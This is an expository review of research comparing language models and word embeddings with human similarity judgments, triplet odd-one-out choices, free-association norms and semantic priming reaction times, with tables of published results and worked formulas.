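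An odd-one-out answer also contains more information, because it implies two comparisons. *Taste Metaphors Ground Emotion Concepts Through the Shared Attribute of Valence* used the triplet *green*, *blue* and *sour*. Someone who picks *sour* implies that *green* and *blue* are closer to each other than either is to *sour*. Other triplets in the same experiment, such as *green*, *envy* and *unripe*, have no obvious answer.

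### From millions of choices to 66 dimensions

The largest set of triplet judgments belongs to THINGS, a database of 1,854 objects that people can name and photograph, such as almonds and satellites. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people, who saw three photographs at a time and picked the odd one out. The 1,854 objects can form about 1.06 billion triplets, so even this dataset covers only 0.44% of them.

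To fill in the rest, Hebart and colleagues used a method called sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE). It gives each object a vector of numbers that are zero or positive. The similarity of objects A and B is the sum of the products of their coordinates, written a·b. The probability that people pick C as the odd one out is

P(C) = exp(a·b) / (exp(a·b) + exp(a·c) + exp(b·c))

Suppose a model has three dimensions (animal, food, metal) and represents a cat as (1.5, 0, 0), a chicken as (1, 1, 0) and a spoon as (0, 0.5, 1.5). The similarities are 1.5 for cat and chicken, 0.5 for chicken and spoon, and 0 for cat and spoon. Their exponentials are 4.48, 1.65 and 1, so the formula predicts that 63% of people will pick the spoon as the odd one out, 23% the cat and 14% the chicken.

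In practice, a program learns the dimensions from people's choices. It starts with random vectors and adjusts them to make those choices more probable. It also penalizes the vectors in proportion to the sum of all their coordinates, which pushes most coordinates to zero. Each object then has only a few large coordinates, and because none is negative, a shared property can only make two objects more similar. The coordinates of word2vec have no such restrictions and usually mean nothing individually.

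The THINGS choices yielded 66 dimensions, and researchers labelled each one by looking at the objects with the highest values on it. The labels in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) include "food-related", "metallic or artificial", "long or thin" and "red". An earlier analysis of 1.46 million choices had found 49 dimensions. With more data, the later analysis separated some properties that had been mixed together, such as being a plant and being green.

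### How predictable a single choice is

The SPoSE vectors correctly predict 64.1% of human choices held out from fitting. The best possible score is well below 100% because people disagree. If 70% of people choose the same object from a triplet, a model can do no better on that triplet than 70%, by always choosing that object. Hebart and colleagues estimated this limit, called the noise ceiling, by giving the same triplets to many people. The ceilings for two sets of triplets were 67.7% and 68.7%.

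The ceiling for SimLex-999 is much closer to perfect because researchers compare a model with an average of many ratings rather than one person's choice.

Some reports divide a model's accuracy by the ceiling, which gives about 95% for the SPoSE vectors but almost 50% for guessing. Subtracting the chance level from both numbers first gives (64.1 − 33.3) / (67.7 − 33.3) ≈ 90% for SPoSE. SPoSE reaches this score with a fixed similarity for each pair, whatever the third object is, so changes of context can explain little more of people's choices, at least when the three objects are chosen at random.

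People are more consistent with themselves than with each other. When the same person saw a triplet again after 16 to 20 other triplets, the estimated ceiling was 86.3%. Some people may have remembered their first answer, so this figure is probably too high. Even so, the gap between 68% and 86% suggests that much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, which a model of the average person cannot predict.

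### Comparing 77 language models

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, used the THINGS data to find which features of a language model are associated with human-like judgments. They tested 77 publicly downloadable models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters (the numbers that a network learns). From THINGS they selected 128 objects, including *lion*, *banjo* and *taxi*, that varied in familiarity, size and whether they were alive or man-made.

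Studdiford and colleagues asked each model 35,000 anchored questions about which of two named items was more similar to a third. A program turned the answers into a vector of 30 numbers for each object. The researchers then fitted these vectors to the human SPoSE vectors by Procrustes analysis, which gives an R² of 1 for a perfect match.

To estimate how many choices they needed, the researchers relied on results showing that the number grows roughly as

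n × d × log₂ n

where n is the number of items and d the number of coordinates for each. There are n × d coordinates to find, and the logarithm reflects the fact that finding an item's place among 128 others by repeated halving takes about seven steps. The estimate is 128 × 30 × 7 = 26,880, and the paper gives 26,900. The formula printed in the paper squares the logarithm, which would give 188,160, so the square must be a mistake. An appendix arrives at 31,288 by using 29 coordinates, a multiplier of 4 and, evidently, logarithms to base 10.

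Neither figure is a strict minimum, because the theory specifies how the required number of choices grows but not the multiplier. The researchers set aside a fifth of the 35,000 choices to check the fit. The remaining 28,000 are enough by the first estimate but not by the second.

The strongest predictor of agreement with people was instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The table gives R² for six models before and after it.

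| Model | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.363 | 0.492 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.143 | 0.460 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.104 | 0.459 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.147 | 0.438 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.299 | 0.414 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.175 | 0.103 |

Qwen2.5-14B had the best result, 0.492. After tuning, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did hardly better than the 4-billion-parameter version. R² correlated with the number of parameters across all the models (r = 0.45), but larger models also tend to have other advantages. In a regression that included all the features, parameter count made no significant contribution of its own. Instruction tuning raised R² by about 0.13. Wider internal layers and the ability to take in longer texts also helped.

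Training on images as well as text made no difference when considered alone, and was associated with slightly lower agreement in the joint regression. However, the study included few such models and gave them only words, like the others, so the result doesn't show how well they would do if they were also given pictures of the objects.

These are correlations among models that companies built in different ways, and some of them change when the regression includes other features. Models with more attention heads, the parts of a network that relate words in a text to one another, showed higher agreement when the number of heads was considered alone but lower agreement when it was analyzed with the other features. The result for instruction tuning is more secure because it also appeared when the researchers repeated the test with 213 emotion words, such as *dread* and *rage*.

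Models with greater general ability tended to agree better with people, but there were exceptions. Scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and knowledge tasks, had a correlation of 0.74 with R². But GPT-5.4, which reportedly scores 90.9 on that test, matched people less well than some of the open models. FastText vectors did notably well despite being far simpler than any LLM in the study.

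### Vectors and answers for word triplets

Instruction tuning might bring a model's knowledge of objects closer to people's, or it might only make the model better at answering the question. An untuned model continues a text, so it may not give a considered answer. Linhardt and colleagues provide evidence that helps distinguish these possibilities, because they measured both the internal vectors and the answers of many of the same models.

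Linhardt and colleagues took their questions from the Three Terms Task, in which people had also judged written words. Borghesani and colleagues generated 10,107 triplets for it by choosing an anchor, usually a THINGS object, and two other nouns at varying distances from it in a fastText model. At least 17 people judged each of 2,555 triplets. Linhardt and colleagues dropped the triplets on which people split evenly and counted how often a model agreed with the majority on the remaining 2,539. A typical person agreed with the majority 82% of the time. As with average ratings, a model can in principle agree more often than a typical person does.

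The following percentages for vectors are from each model's best layer.

| Model | Vectors, untuned | Vectors, tuned | Answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 66 | 80 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67 | 78 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67 | 79 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77 | 79 | 70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77 | 82 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 82 | 82 |

Tuning improved the vectors of the Qwen models considerably, but those of Gemma and Llama only slightly. In the study by Studdiford and colleagues, which used the models' answers instead of their vectors, tuning raised the R² of Gemma 2 9B from 0.178 to 0.440. The two measures are not directly comparable, but much of that increase probably comes from the model answering the question better rather than from better vectors.

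Model size affected the scores for answers but not for vectors. Among untuned models, an OpenELM model with only 450 million parameters had the highest vector score, 82%. Its lead may be due to chance, since a score based on 2,539 triplets is uncertain by about 1.5 percentage points either way. Choosing each model's best layer on the same triplets also raises every model's score a little.

How agreement with people changed across layers differed between models. In OpenELM-1.1B, agreement rose almost steadily through the first two-thirds of the network. In the untuned Gemma 2 2B, it had two peaks, which tuning largely smoothed out. A researcher who always takes vectors from the same layer, such as the middle one, may therefore rank models by how well that layer happens to suit each model.

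The disagreements between models and people often involve the difference between similarity and relatedness. When asked whether *rat* or *meow* is closer in meaning to *cat*, most people chose *meow*, but *rat* was closer in every untuned model. For *dryer*, people preferred *lint* to *dishwasher*, but *dishwasher* was closer in the models. The models would be right under the SimLex-999 instructions, since cats and rats are both animals. The Three Terms Task deliberately doesn't specify the kind of closeness, so a model can lose points for consistently using a reasonable criterion that most people don't use.

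Linhardt and colleagues also tested whether the anchor's distances to the two options differ less in triplets that people disagree about. Larger differences correlated with stronger human agreement, but only weakly, at below 0.4 even for the models that best matched the majority's choices.

### Whether different tasks give the same picture

If a person's answers in several tasks depend on the same knowledge, each task should reveal roughly the same pattern of similarities. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, using 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians.

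The researchers used three kinds of human data. Belgian students had listed properties of the items in Dutch for an earlier project. In the United States, 18 people made 3,600 anchored choices, and another 10 rated all 435 pairs from 1 to 7. GPT-3 did the same three tasks. The researchers used each set of answers to place the 30 items in a three-dimensional space, then calculated how much of the variation one space explained in another.

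| | Human property lists | Human choices | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human property lists | – | 96% | 84% |
| Human choices | 96% | – | 72% |
| Human ratings | 84% | 72% | – |
| GPT-3 property lists | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| GPT-3 choices | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| GPT-3 ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

The human results agreed well with one another even though the participants differed in language and country. GPT-3's ratings matched neither people's answers nor its own answers in the other two tasks. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people draw on the same store of concepts in all three tasks, while an LLM's representation of a word depends on the surrounding text, including the instructions.

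The evidence for GPT-3's incoherence comes mainly from its ratings. Its property lists and choices shared 72% of their variation, as much as people's choices and ratings did. GPT-3 may have had particular difficulty with numerical scales, which is another reason to prefer choices. The agreement between the human tasks is also less impressive than it looks, because the items fall into two very different groups, and any task in which people separate snakes from hammers will produce broadly similar spaces. The spaces derived from human choices and ratings had little further structure within each group.

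Later experiments with newer models tested parts of the claim. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025), Studdiford and colleagues used 46 round objects, some fruits or vegetables and the rest man-made, to test whether models could switch between judging by kind and judging by size. When the question mentioned neither kind nor size, two versions of Gemma 2 and one of Qwen2.5 tended to judge by kind. Instructions in the prompt steered the models better than direct changes to their internal vectors did. But even when a model answered the size questions accurately, the space built from its choices was a poor match for the one built from people's choices.

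That experiment varied the instructions within one task, so it doesn't show whether an LLM is less consistent across tasks than people are. Comparing a model's vectors with its answers doesn't show this either, because researchers have no equivalent of the vectors for people. A direct test would repeat all three tasks with current LLMs and with people, using many more concepts from many categories.

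Such a test would also benefit from well-chosen triplets, because most theories will predict the same answer for three objects drawn at random. *AI‐Enhanced Semantic Feature Norms for 786 Concepts* compared property lists written by people with lists that an AI model had helped to complete, and selected 1,424 triplets on which the two disagreed. For example, the AI-assisted lists placed *accordion* closer to *flute* than to *geyser*, while the human lists placed it closer to *geyser*. Thirty-one students then judged every triplet.

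### When people see pictures and models read words

People judged the THINGS objects from photographs, while most of the language models compared with them received only the objects' names. A photograph shows a particular object's colour, shape and texture, so someone may pair a strawberry with a fire engine because both are red in the pictures. A model given only the words *strawberry* and *fire engine* is less likely to pair them. A photograph also shows which meaning of a word is intended. Studdiford and colleagues found that models agreed less with people on words with several meanings, and less on animals and food than on furniture and containers.

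In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared text and image inputs. They gave the 4.7 million THINGS triplets to GPT-3.5 as names with short definitions and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as photographs. They then used SPoSE to derive 66 dimensions from each model's choices.

Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. GPT-3.5 had no dimensions for colours or shapes, but it divided some categories more finely than people did. For example, it had separate dimensions for vegetables and fruits, and for frozen treats and hot drinks. Gemini had dimensions for roundness and graininess but none for red or black.

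Vectors derived from Gemini's choices predicted further Gemini choices with 63.4% accuracy. Vectors derived from human choices predicted further human choices almost equally well, with 64.1% accuracy. Neither figure measures how often Gemini agrees with people.

Seeing the photographs probably helped Gemini, but Gemini and GPT-3.5 are also different models with different training. Du and colleagues found that a language model's choices were closer to people's when it was given descriptions of the individual photographs instead of general definitions. This is better evidence that the input matters, because the model stayed the same. Linhardt and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the method of captioning the THINGS photographs had a large effect on the results.

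Xu and colleagues likewise compared LLaMA3-70B's vectors, which came from text, with THINGS choices that people had made from images. Some of the model's disagreement with people may therefore reflect the lack of images rather than a poor representation of the concepts. The lack of images may also have lowered the best R² in the study of 77 models, which was 0.49. Comparisons between two text models are less affected, since neither had the images, although a model trained on more text about what things look like could still have an advantage.

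Giving both people and models words removes the mismatch, as in the Three Terms Task and the experiments by Suresh and colleagues. It also lets researchers study concepts that can't be photographed. *Taxonomic structure in a set of abstract concepts* collected odd-one-out choices among 50 abstract nouns from 1,104 people. Researchers could measure the mismatch by giving the same THINGS triplets to one group of people as photographs and to another as words. The agreement between the two groups would be a fairer standard for a text model than the agreement among people who all saw the pictures.

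## Comparing models with people through word associations

In rating and triplet experiments, researchers choose the words that people compare. In free association, they supply only a cue, and people respond with whatever words come to mind. The responses can include things people know but seldom write down. As De Deyne, Perfors and Navarro (2016) point out in *Predicting human similarity judgments with distributional models*, *yellow* is a very common response to *banana*, but people rarely write *yellow banana* because most bananas are yellow.

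### Cues, responses and association strength

The University of South Florida norms, the source of most SimLex-999 pairs, record only one response from each person to a given cue. *Modeling Abnormal Priming in Alzheimer's Patients with a Free Association Network* describes how over 6,000 people wrote down the first word that each cue brought to mind. This procedure misses many weaker associations. For example, most people respond to *umbrella* with *rain*, so the norms don't record what else they associate with umbrellas.

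Participants in the Small World of Words project give three responses to each cue. In *Better explanations of lexical and semantic cognition*, De Deyne, Navarro and Storms (2012) used this procedure with over 12,000 cues and more than 70,000 participants. The project now collects responses in about 20 languages. Its English norms contain 100 people's responses to each of 12,282 cues.

The participants are mostly unpaid volunteers who find the project's website, so they don't represent the whole population. In *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms*, 71% are women, and 65% of those who stated their education have a higher education degree. The free-text responses also need cleaning. The German team used an LLM to correct the last 2.8% of responses, which other spelling checks had not resolved. The LLM was right in only 66% of test cases, so the published data also include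 the original responses.

Association strength is the share of people who give a particular response:

S(cue, response) = people who gave the response / people who responded to the cue

*Sand* makes up 47% of first responses to *beach*, so the strength from *beach* to *sand* is 0.47. The strength from *sand* to *beach* may be quite different because the competing responses are different, such as *sea* and *sun* for *beach*, and *desert* and *castle* for *sand*.

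### Scoring a model on one cue

To test static vectors on *beach*, a program ranks every other word in the vocabulary by its cosine with *beach* and checks the rank of *sand*. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cues for which people's most common response ranks first.

The cosine between two words is the same in both directions, but each word can rank differently among the other's neighbors. For example, *sand* could be the closest word to *beach* even if *gravel* and *soil* were both closer to *sand* than *beach* is. Ranking words by cosine can therefore reproduce some of the asymmetry in people's responses, but it doesn't predict what share of people will give each response.

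With an LLM, researchers can repeat the same question 100 times and treat the answers as if they came from 100 people. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) did this in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*. *Sand* made up 49% of first responses to *beach* from Mistral-7B, 31% from Llama-3.1-8B and 100% from Qwen2.5-32B. Mistral and Qwen are both correct by top-1 accuracy. But people gave 30 different first responses, Mistral gave 17 and Qwen gave one, so the variety in Mistral's responses is much closer to that of a group of people.

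### Five association tasks

Song, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better?*, compared three kinds of model on five tasks. They took cosines from five sets of static vectors and from six older contextual models (two versions each of BERT, GPT-2 and T5), and gave written instructions to three LLMs.

1. In the multiple-choice task, the model sees a cue and three candidates: people's most common response, a response that only one person gave, and a random word. For *accept*, these are *receive*, *love* and *souls*.
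2. In the open task, the model has to find the most common response without a list of candidates. The cosine models rank 101,607 words, and the LLMs write a ranked list of 30.
3. The reverse task gives five words and asks for the word that connects them. For *plane*, *fresh*, *water*, *breathe* and *force*, the answer is *air*. For the cosine models, a program averages the five vectors and looks for the nearest word.
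4. The fourth task presents 100 triads of concrete words and 100 of abstract words, and the model picks the most related pair in each. For *banana*, *cherry* and *pineapple*, 65% of people chose *banana* and *pineapple*.
5. The last task uses 100 triads of words with only remote connections, such as *fence*, *mask* and *salt*. Here 80% of people paired *fence* with *mask*.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the static and contextual models, it shows the best result on each task.

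| Task | Items | Static | Contextual | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 11,431 | 83.3 | 71.3 | 86.8 | 86.7 | 79.5 |
| Open | 11,431 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 30.1 | 35.6 | 32.4 |
| Reverse | 3,650 | 24.1 | 14.1 | 35.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 |
| Concrete and abstract triads | 200 | 69.0 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 51.0 | 51.5 |
| Remote triads | 100 | 66.0 | 58.0 | 63.0 | 46.0 | 38.0 |

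The LLMs were better at retrieving words, especially in the open task. On the triads, the best static vectors did better than DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 and at least as well as GPT-4.1. With 100 triads, a score of 66% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the small difference between the static vectors and GPT-4.1 on the remote triads could be due to chance.

Song and colleagues suggest that the first two tasks depend mainly on similarity, which LLMs handle better, and that the triads depend mainly on relatedness, which suits static vectors. This explanation fits *accept* and *receive*, but many common associations, such as *beach* and *sand*, are between words that are related without being similar.

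The gap in the open task may be so large simply because the word nearest to a singular noun is often its plural, as in Linzen's analogy tests. People asked for an association to *banana* are unlikely to answer *bananas*, so a program that returns the nearest word will often be wrong even if the vectors contain the right association. When Song and colleagues offered only three candidates, the best static vectors came within four points of GPT-4.1. Most of the errors were also understandable. In 1,408 of them, GPT-4.1 chose the response that one person had given, and in only 80 did it choose the random word.

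The results on the triads depend heavily on the prompt. The main experiment used short instructions without examples. When Song and colleagues tested longer instructions with three solved examples, DeepSeek-V3's score on the concrete and abstract triads rose from 50.5% to 75%, above the best static vectors. GPT-4.1's score rose from 62% to 67.5%, and to 68% on the remote triads. The models had to answer with pairs of letters, such as *AC* for the first and third words, so the examples may have helped them with this format as well as with the associations. In the open task, the longer prompt made little difference to GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

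On samples of 200 items, letting Qwen3 reason before answering raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 89% in the multiple-choice task but lowered it from 32.5% to 28.5% in the open one. Perhaps deliberation doesn't help in a task that asks people for the first thing that comes to mind.

The contextual models' low scores also partly reflect how the researchers obtained the vectors. They used only the last layer, and gave each model either the word alone or the word at the end of the sentence *My target word is …*. In earlier experiments with BERT, vectors from other layers and vectors averaged over natural sentences matched human judgments better.

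Song and colleagues warn against comparing word-embedding models directly with LLMs, because they used cosines for the former and prompts for the latter. Instructions can guide an LLM towards the kind of relation the task requires, while a cosine may reflect relations other than association. They recommend testing LLMs' internal vectors on the same tasks. Until someone does, the results show which method works better for collecting associations, but not which model contains more knowledge of them.

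### Typical and varied responses

Song and colleagues scored the open task against one response per cue, so the score did not penalize a model for giving less varied responses than people. Rodriguez and colleagues measured variety separately by giving 490 English cues to Mistral, Llama and Qwen 100 times each at four temperatures.

Temperature controls how randomly an LLM chooses among possible continuations. A program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If *sand* is nine times as probable as *sea* at a temperature of 1, it is three times as probable at 2, since √9 = 3. At 0.3 it is about 1,500 times as probable, so the model almost always answers *sand*.

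Rodriguez and colleagues also measured how typical the responses were of people. A strength of 0.2 may be high for a cue that elicits many different responses but low for one with an obvious response, so they standardised the strengths for each cue:

typicality = (strength of the response − average strength) / standard deviation of the strengths

The average and standard deviation are calculated over the distinct responses to the cue. In an invented example, ten people respond to *beach*, of whom five say *sand*, three *sea*, one *sun* and one *towel*. The strengths are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.166. *Sand* then has a typicality of 1.51, *sea* 0.30, and *sun* and *towel* −0.90 each. A word that nobody gave has a strength of 0 and a typicality of −1.51.

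The ten people have an average typicality of 0.66. A model that always answers *sand* scores 1.51. A model that scores above the human average therefore gives people's most common responses more often than people do, which makes it less like a group of people.

These are the averages over the 490 cues, using first responses only:

| | Temperature | Different responses per cue | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
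| People | – | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

No setting matched people on both variety and typicality. At a temperature of 2, Mistral came close to human variety, but it gave many responses that few or no people had given. At 0.3, its typicality almost matched people's, but it gave fewer than three different responses per cue. Qwen hardly changed with temperature. Rodriguez and colleagues compare it to a single prototypical person who always gives the most popular answer, and suggest that larger models tend to behave this way. That is uncertain, because they tested only one larger model, and it came from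 a different company than the other two.

It is also debatable whether an LLM should vary as much as 100 people. Some of the variety in the norms comes from differences between people, and one person who answered the same cue 100 times might repeat *sand* quite often too. In *LLM-Generated Word Association Norms* (2024), Abramski, Lavorati and colleagues tried to simulate different people by giving Mistral the age, gender and other details of each participant in the English norms. This reduced the number of different responses from 43,993 to 32,792, compared with 134,217 from people.

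### Concreteness and stereotypes

Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025) describe the largest published set of LLM associations in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*. They gave Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku each cue from the English Small World of Words 100 times, asking for three responses each time. For the 11,545 cues that remained after cleaning, people had given 116,640 different responses, Llama 105,367, Mistral 41,369 and Haiku 15,275.

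These totals include some nonsense. Mistral gave *input* and *output* far more often than people did, probably because both words appeared in the prompt. Rodriguez and colleagues also note that the temperature was never reported, so it is unclear how much of the difference in variety comes from this setting rather than from the models.

In the 2024 experiment, Mistral's word associations showed weaker concreteness effects and stronger social biases than people's. Researchers sometimes cite these norms as evidence that this is true of LLMs in general, but the experiment tested no other model.

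One concreteness effect is that people give fewer different responses to concrete cues than to abstract ones, and agree more on the most common responses. Abramski, Lavorati and colleagues found no such pattern in Mistral's responses without profiles, and only a faint one with them. Rodriguez and colleagues tested a different effect, whether responses are more concrete than their cues. They found that people and all three models tended to respond to abstract words with more concrete ones, and that temperature made almost no difference.

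The evidence for stronger bias came from the ten most common responses to *man* and to *woman*. Without profiles, Mistral's responses to *woman* included *hair*, *makeup* and *fashion*, and its responses to *man* included *suit*, *computer* and *work*. People mostly gave words such as *girl*, *lady* and *boy*, though *beauty* and *strong* also appeared.

A broader test did not confirm this difference. In a preprint of the "LLM World of Words" paper, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) built networks from the responses by linking each cue to its responses. In simulations, they activated a word such as *woman* or *man*, let the activation spread along the links, and measured how much reached 50 adjectives stereotypically applied to women or men, such as *gentle* and *dominant*.

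All four networks showed a gender bias, and people's was stronger than the models' in five of six comparisons. For the adjectives associated with women, the effect size was 0.69 for people, 0.67 for Haiku, 0.32 for Mistral and 0.15 for Llama. For those associated with men, it was 0.70 for people, 0.72 for Llama, 0.41 for Haiku and 0.20 for Mistral.

The two tests measure different things because the first uses direct responses to two cues and the second includes indirect links through other words. Part of the contrast in the first test may come from opposites. People most often respond to *man* with *woman* and to *dog* with *cat*, but neither response was among Mistral's top ten for its cue.

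In *The truth is no diaper*, Vintar and Javoršek (2025) suggest a similar explanation for why three LLMs responded to negative Slovene words with less pleasant words than people did. For 20 negative cues, such as the words for *death* and *violence*, the average pleasantness of the responses was 0.37 for people and between 0.25 and 0.29 for the LLMs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The LLMs almost never gave opposites, which for a negative cue would often be pleasant words. Between 14% and 23% of the LLMs' responses overlapped with people's, but even the overlap between people typically doesn't exceed 40%.

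### Predicting ratings from associations

Associations can also model word meaning. If each cue is a row in a table and each response a column, the counts in a row form a vector for the cue. *Cup* and *mug* get similar vectors if people respond to them with the same words, even if few people respond to one with the other.

De Deyne, Perfors and Navarro built such vectors from 300 responses to each of about 10,000 English cues. They replaced the raw counts with positive pointwise mutual information, which gives more weight to responses that are distinctive of a cue:

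PPMI(cue, response) = max(0, log₂(P(response | cue) / P(response)))

Here P(response | cue) is the response's share of all responses to the cue, and P(response) is its share of all responses in the norms. If *water* makes up 10% of responses to *beach* and 1% of all responses, its value is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3. If *dune* makes up 1% of responses to *beach* and 0.01% of all responses, its value is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6, although fewer people gave it.

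A second version added indirect links. If P is the table of association strengths and I is the table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, the new table is

G = I + αP + α²P² + α³P³ + … = (I − αP)⁻¹

Each term covers paths one step longer than the last, and α, set to 0.75, makes longer paths count less. If 10% of responses to *tiger* were *stripes* and 20% of responses to *stripes* were *zebra*, the path from *tiger* to *zebra* would add 0.75² × 0.10 × 0.20 ≈ 0.011. The researchers then applied PPMI to the new table. In their data, people gave 92 different responses to *tiger*, and indirect links added over 500 more words, including *zebra* and *cheetah*.

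For comparison, they trained word2vec on 2.16 billion words of film subtitles, web pages, fiction, news and simple encyclopedia articles. The table shows Spearman correlations with human judgments for six of the eight datasets and their average across all eight.

| Dataset | word2vec | Direct associations | With indirect links |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| WordSim-353, related pairs | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
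| MTURK-771 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MEN | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| RG-65 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Remote triads | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Average of all eight | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Asking for three responses improved the results. With first responses only, the average for direct associations fell from 0.78 to 0.67, slightly below word2vec. The version with indirect links fell only to 0.78, because it could fill in many of the missing associations. Published GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words averaged 0.70, so a larger corpus was not enough to match the three-response averages.

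An obvious objection is that this approach uses one human judgment to predict another. People who respond to *umbrella* with *rain* and people who rate the two words as related use much the same knowledge. De Deyne, Perfors and Navarro accept that this makes the result "unsurprising", but point out that the association vectors used only about 260 responses per word, far less data than word2vec had. This comparison isn't fair, however, because each response draws on what a person has learned over a lifetime. The association vectors also don't explain how people acquired their knowledge, whereas word2vec at least shows how much of it they could have learned from text.

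The comparison can still show what text vectors lack. If people's associations predict their ratings much better than a text model does, the ratings contain predictable information that the model lacks. By this measure, newer models trained on text have caught up on similarity but not on relatedness. The LLaMA3-70B vectors that Xu and colleagues obtained with dictionary definitions reached 0.776 on SimLex-999, above both association models, but at most 0.755 on MTURK-771, well below both.

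Researchers can also combine the two sources. De Deyne, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning large language models with human word associations for single-word semantic representation*, trained Llama-3.1-8B further on individual people's responses. They chose a temperature that made the model's responses as varied as people's, then tested it on cues left out of the training and on unpublished responses that the original model could not have seen. People's most common response typically ranked first among the trained model's responses and third among the original model's. A network built from the trained model's responses was also often among the best predictors of similarity and relatedness ratings. The earlier objection still applies, since the improvement came from human associations. However, the trained model can produce associations for words that no one has used as cues.

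## Predicting reaction times from word vectors

People who rate two words or write down an association have time to consider what the researcher wants. They may decide, for example, that opposites shouldn't count as similar, or leave out an embarrassing response. Such decisions affect reaction times less, because people respond in well under a second and don't have to say anything about meaning.

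In a lexical decision experiment, people see a string of letters and press one key if it is a word and another if it isn't. In a naming experiment, they read a word aloud. In both tasks, people respond faster to a word such as *dog* (the target) just after a related word such as *cat* (the prime) than after an unrelated one such as *table*. This effect, which David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt described in 1971, is called semantic priming.

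Participants' strategies can still affect the results. *Predicting Human Semantic Priming Using Multilingual Large Language Models* (Rojewska, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, describes three ways priming can arise. Reading *cat* may automatically make related words easier to recognise. Given enough time, participants may also guess which word is coming. In lexical decision, they may check whether the target is related to the prime, because a related target must be a word.

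To limit how much people guess the target in advance or think back to the prime, researchers often present the target within about 250 milliseconds of the prime. They can also make related pairs rare, or have people respond to the prime as well so that the pairing is less obvious. Researchers disagree about whether the remaining priming is fully automatic, as Heyman, De Deyne and colleagues (2015) acknowledge.

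### How much a cosine adds

The Semantic Priming Project, which Keith Hutchison and colleagues published in 2013, contains lexical decision and naming times for 1,661 English target words. It pairs each target with four primes, two related and two unrelated, which makes 6,644 pairs. The target appeared either 200 or 1,200 milliseconds after the start of the prime.

Much of the variation in such times is unrelated to the prime. For example, people recognise common words faster than rare ones, whatever comes before them. Researchers therefore first predict reaction times from these other influences with a regression. They then add the model's similarity between prime and target, and report how much the explained variance (R²) increases.

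In *Explaining human performance in psycholinguistic tasks with models of semantic similarity*, Mandera, Keuleers and Brysbaert (2016) applied this procedure to 5,734 pairs from the project. They standardised each person's times, so that slow and fast readers counted equally, and averaged them for each pair. Their baseline used the prime's and target's frequency, length and number of similarly spelled words. It explained 38.9% of the variance in lexical decision times and 31.2% in naming times.

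With so many pairs, even a tiny improvement is statistically significant. Suppose that adding a model's cosines raises R² from 0.400 to 0.401. The test statistic is

F = (increase in R²) × (n − k − 1) / (1 − new R²)

where n is the number of pairs and k the number of predictors. With 5,734 pairs and seven predictors, F = 0.001 × 5,726 / 0.599 ≈ 9.6, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Yet the cosines explain only a tenth of a percentage point of the variance. With 200 pairs, the same increase would give an F of 0.3.

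The worst model that Mandera and colleagues tested had an F of 367 in lexical decision and 100 in naming. By the same formula, its cosines added about 3.7 percentage points to the explained variance in lexical decision and 1.2 in naming. Even these gains partly reflect the easy distinction between related and unrelated pairs. The analysis included both, so a model could improve the prediction by separating them, even if it couldn't predict which related primes help most.

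### Counting and predicting

Mandera and colleagues compared a count model similar to HAL with both forms of word2vec, CBOW and skip-gram. They varied the context window from 1 to 10 words on each side and trained the models on 2 billion words of web text, 385 million words of film and television subtitles, or both.

In lexical decision, the best count model did slightly better than the best prediction model, but its performance fell quickly as the window widened. In naming, the prediction models generally did better. Models trained on subtitles often beat those trained on the much larger web corpus, perhaps because subtitles are closer to everyday speech.

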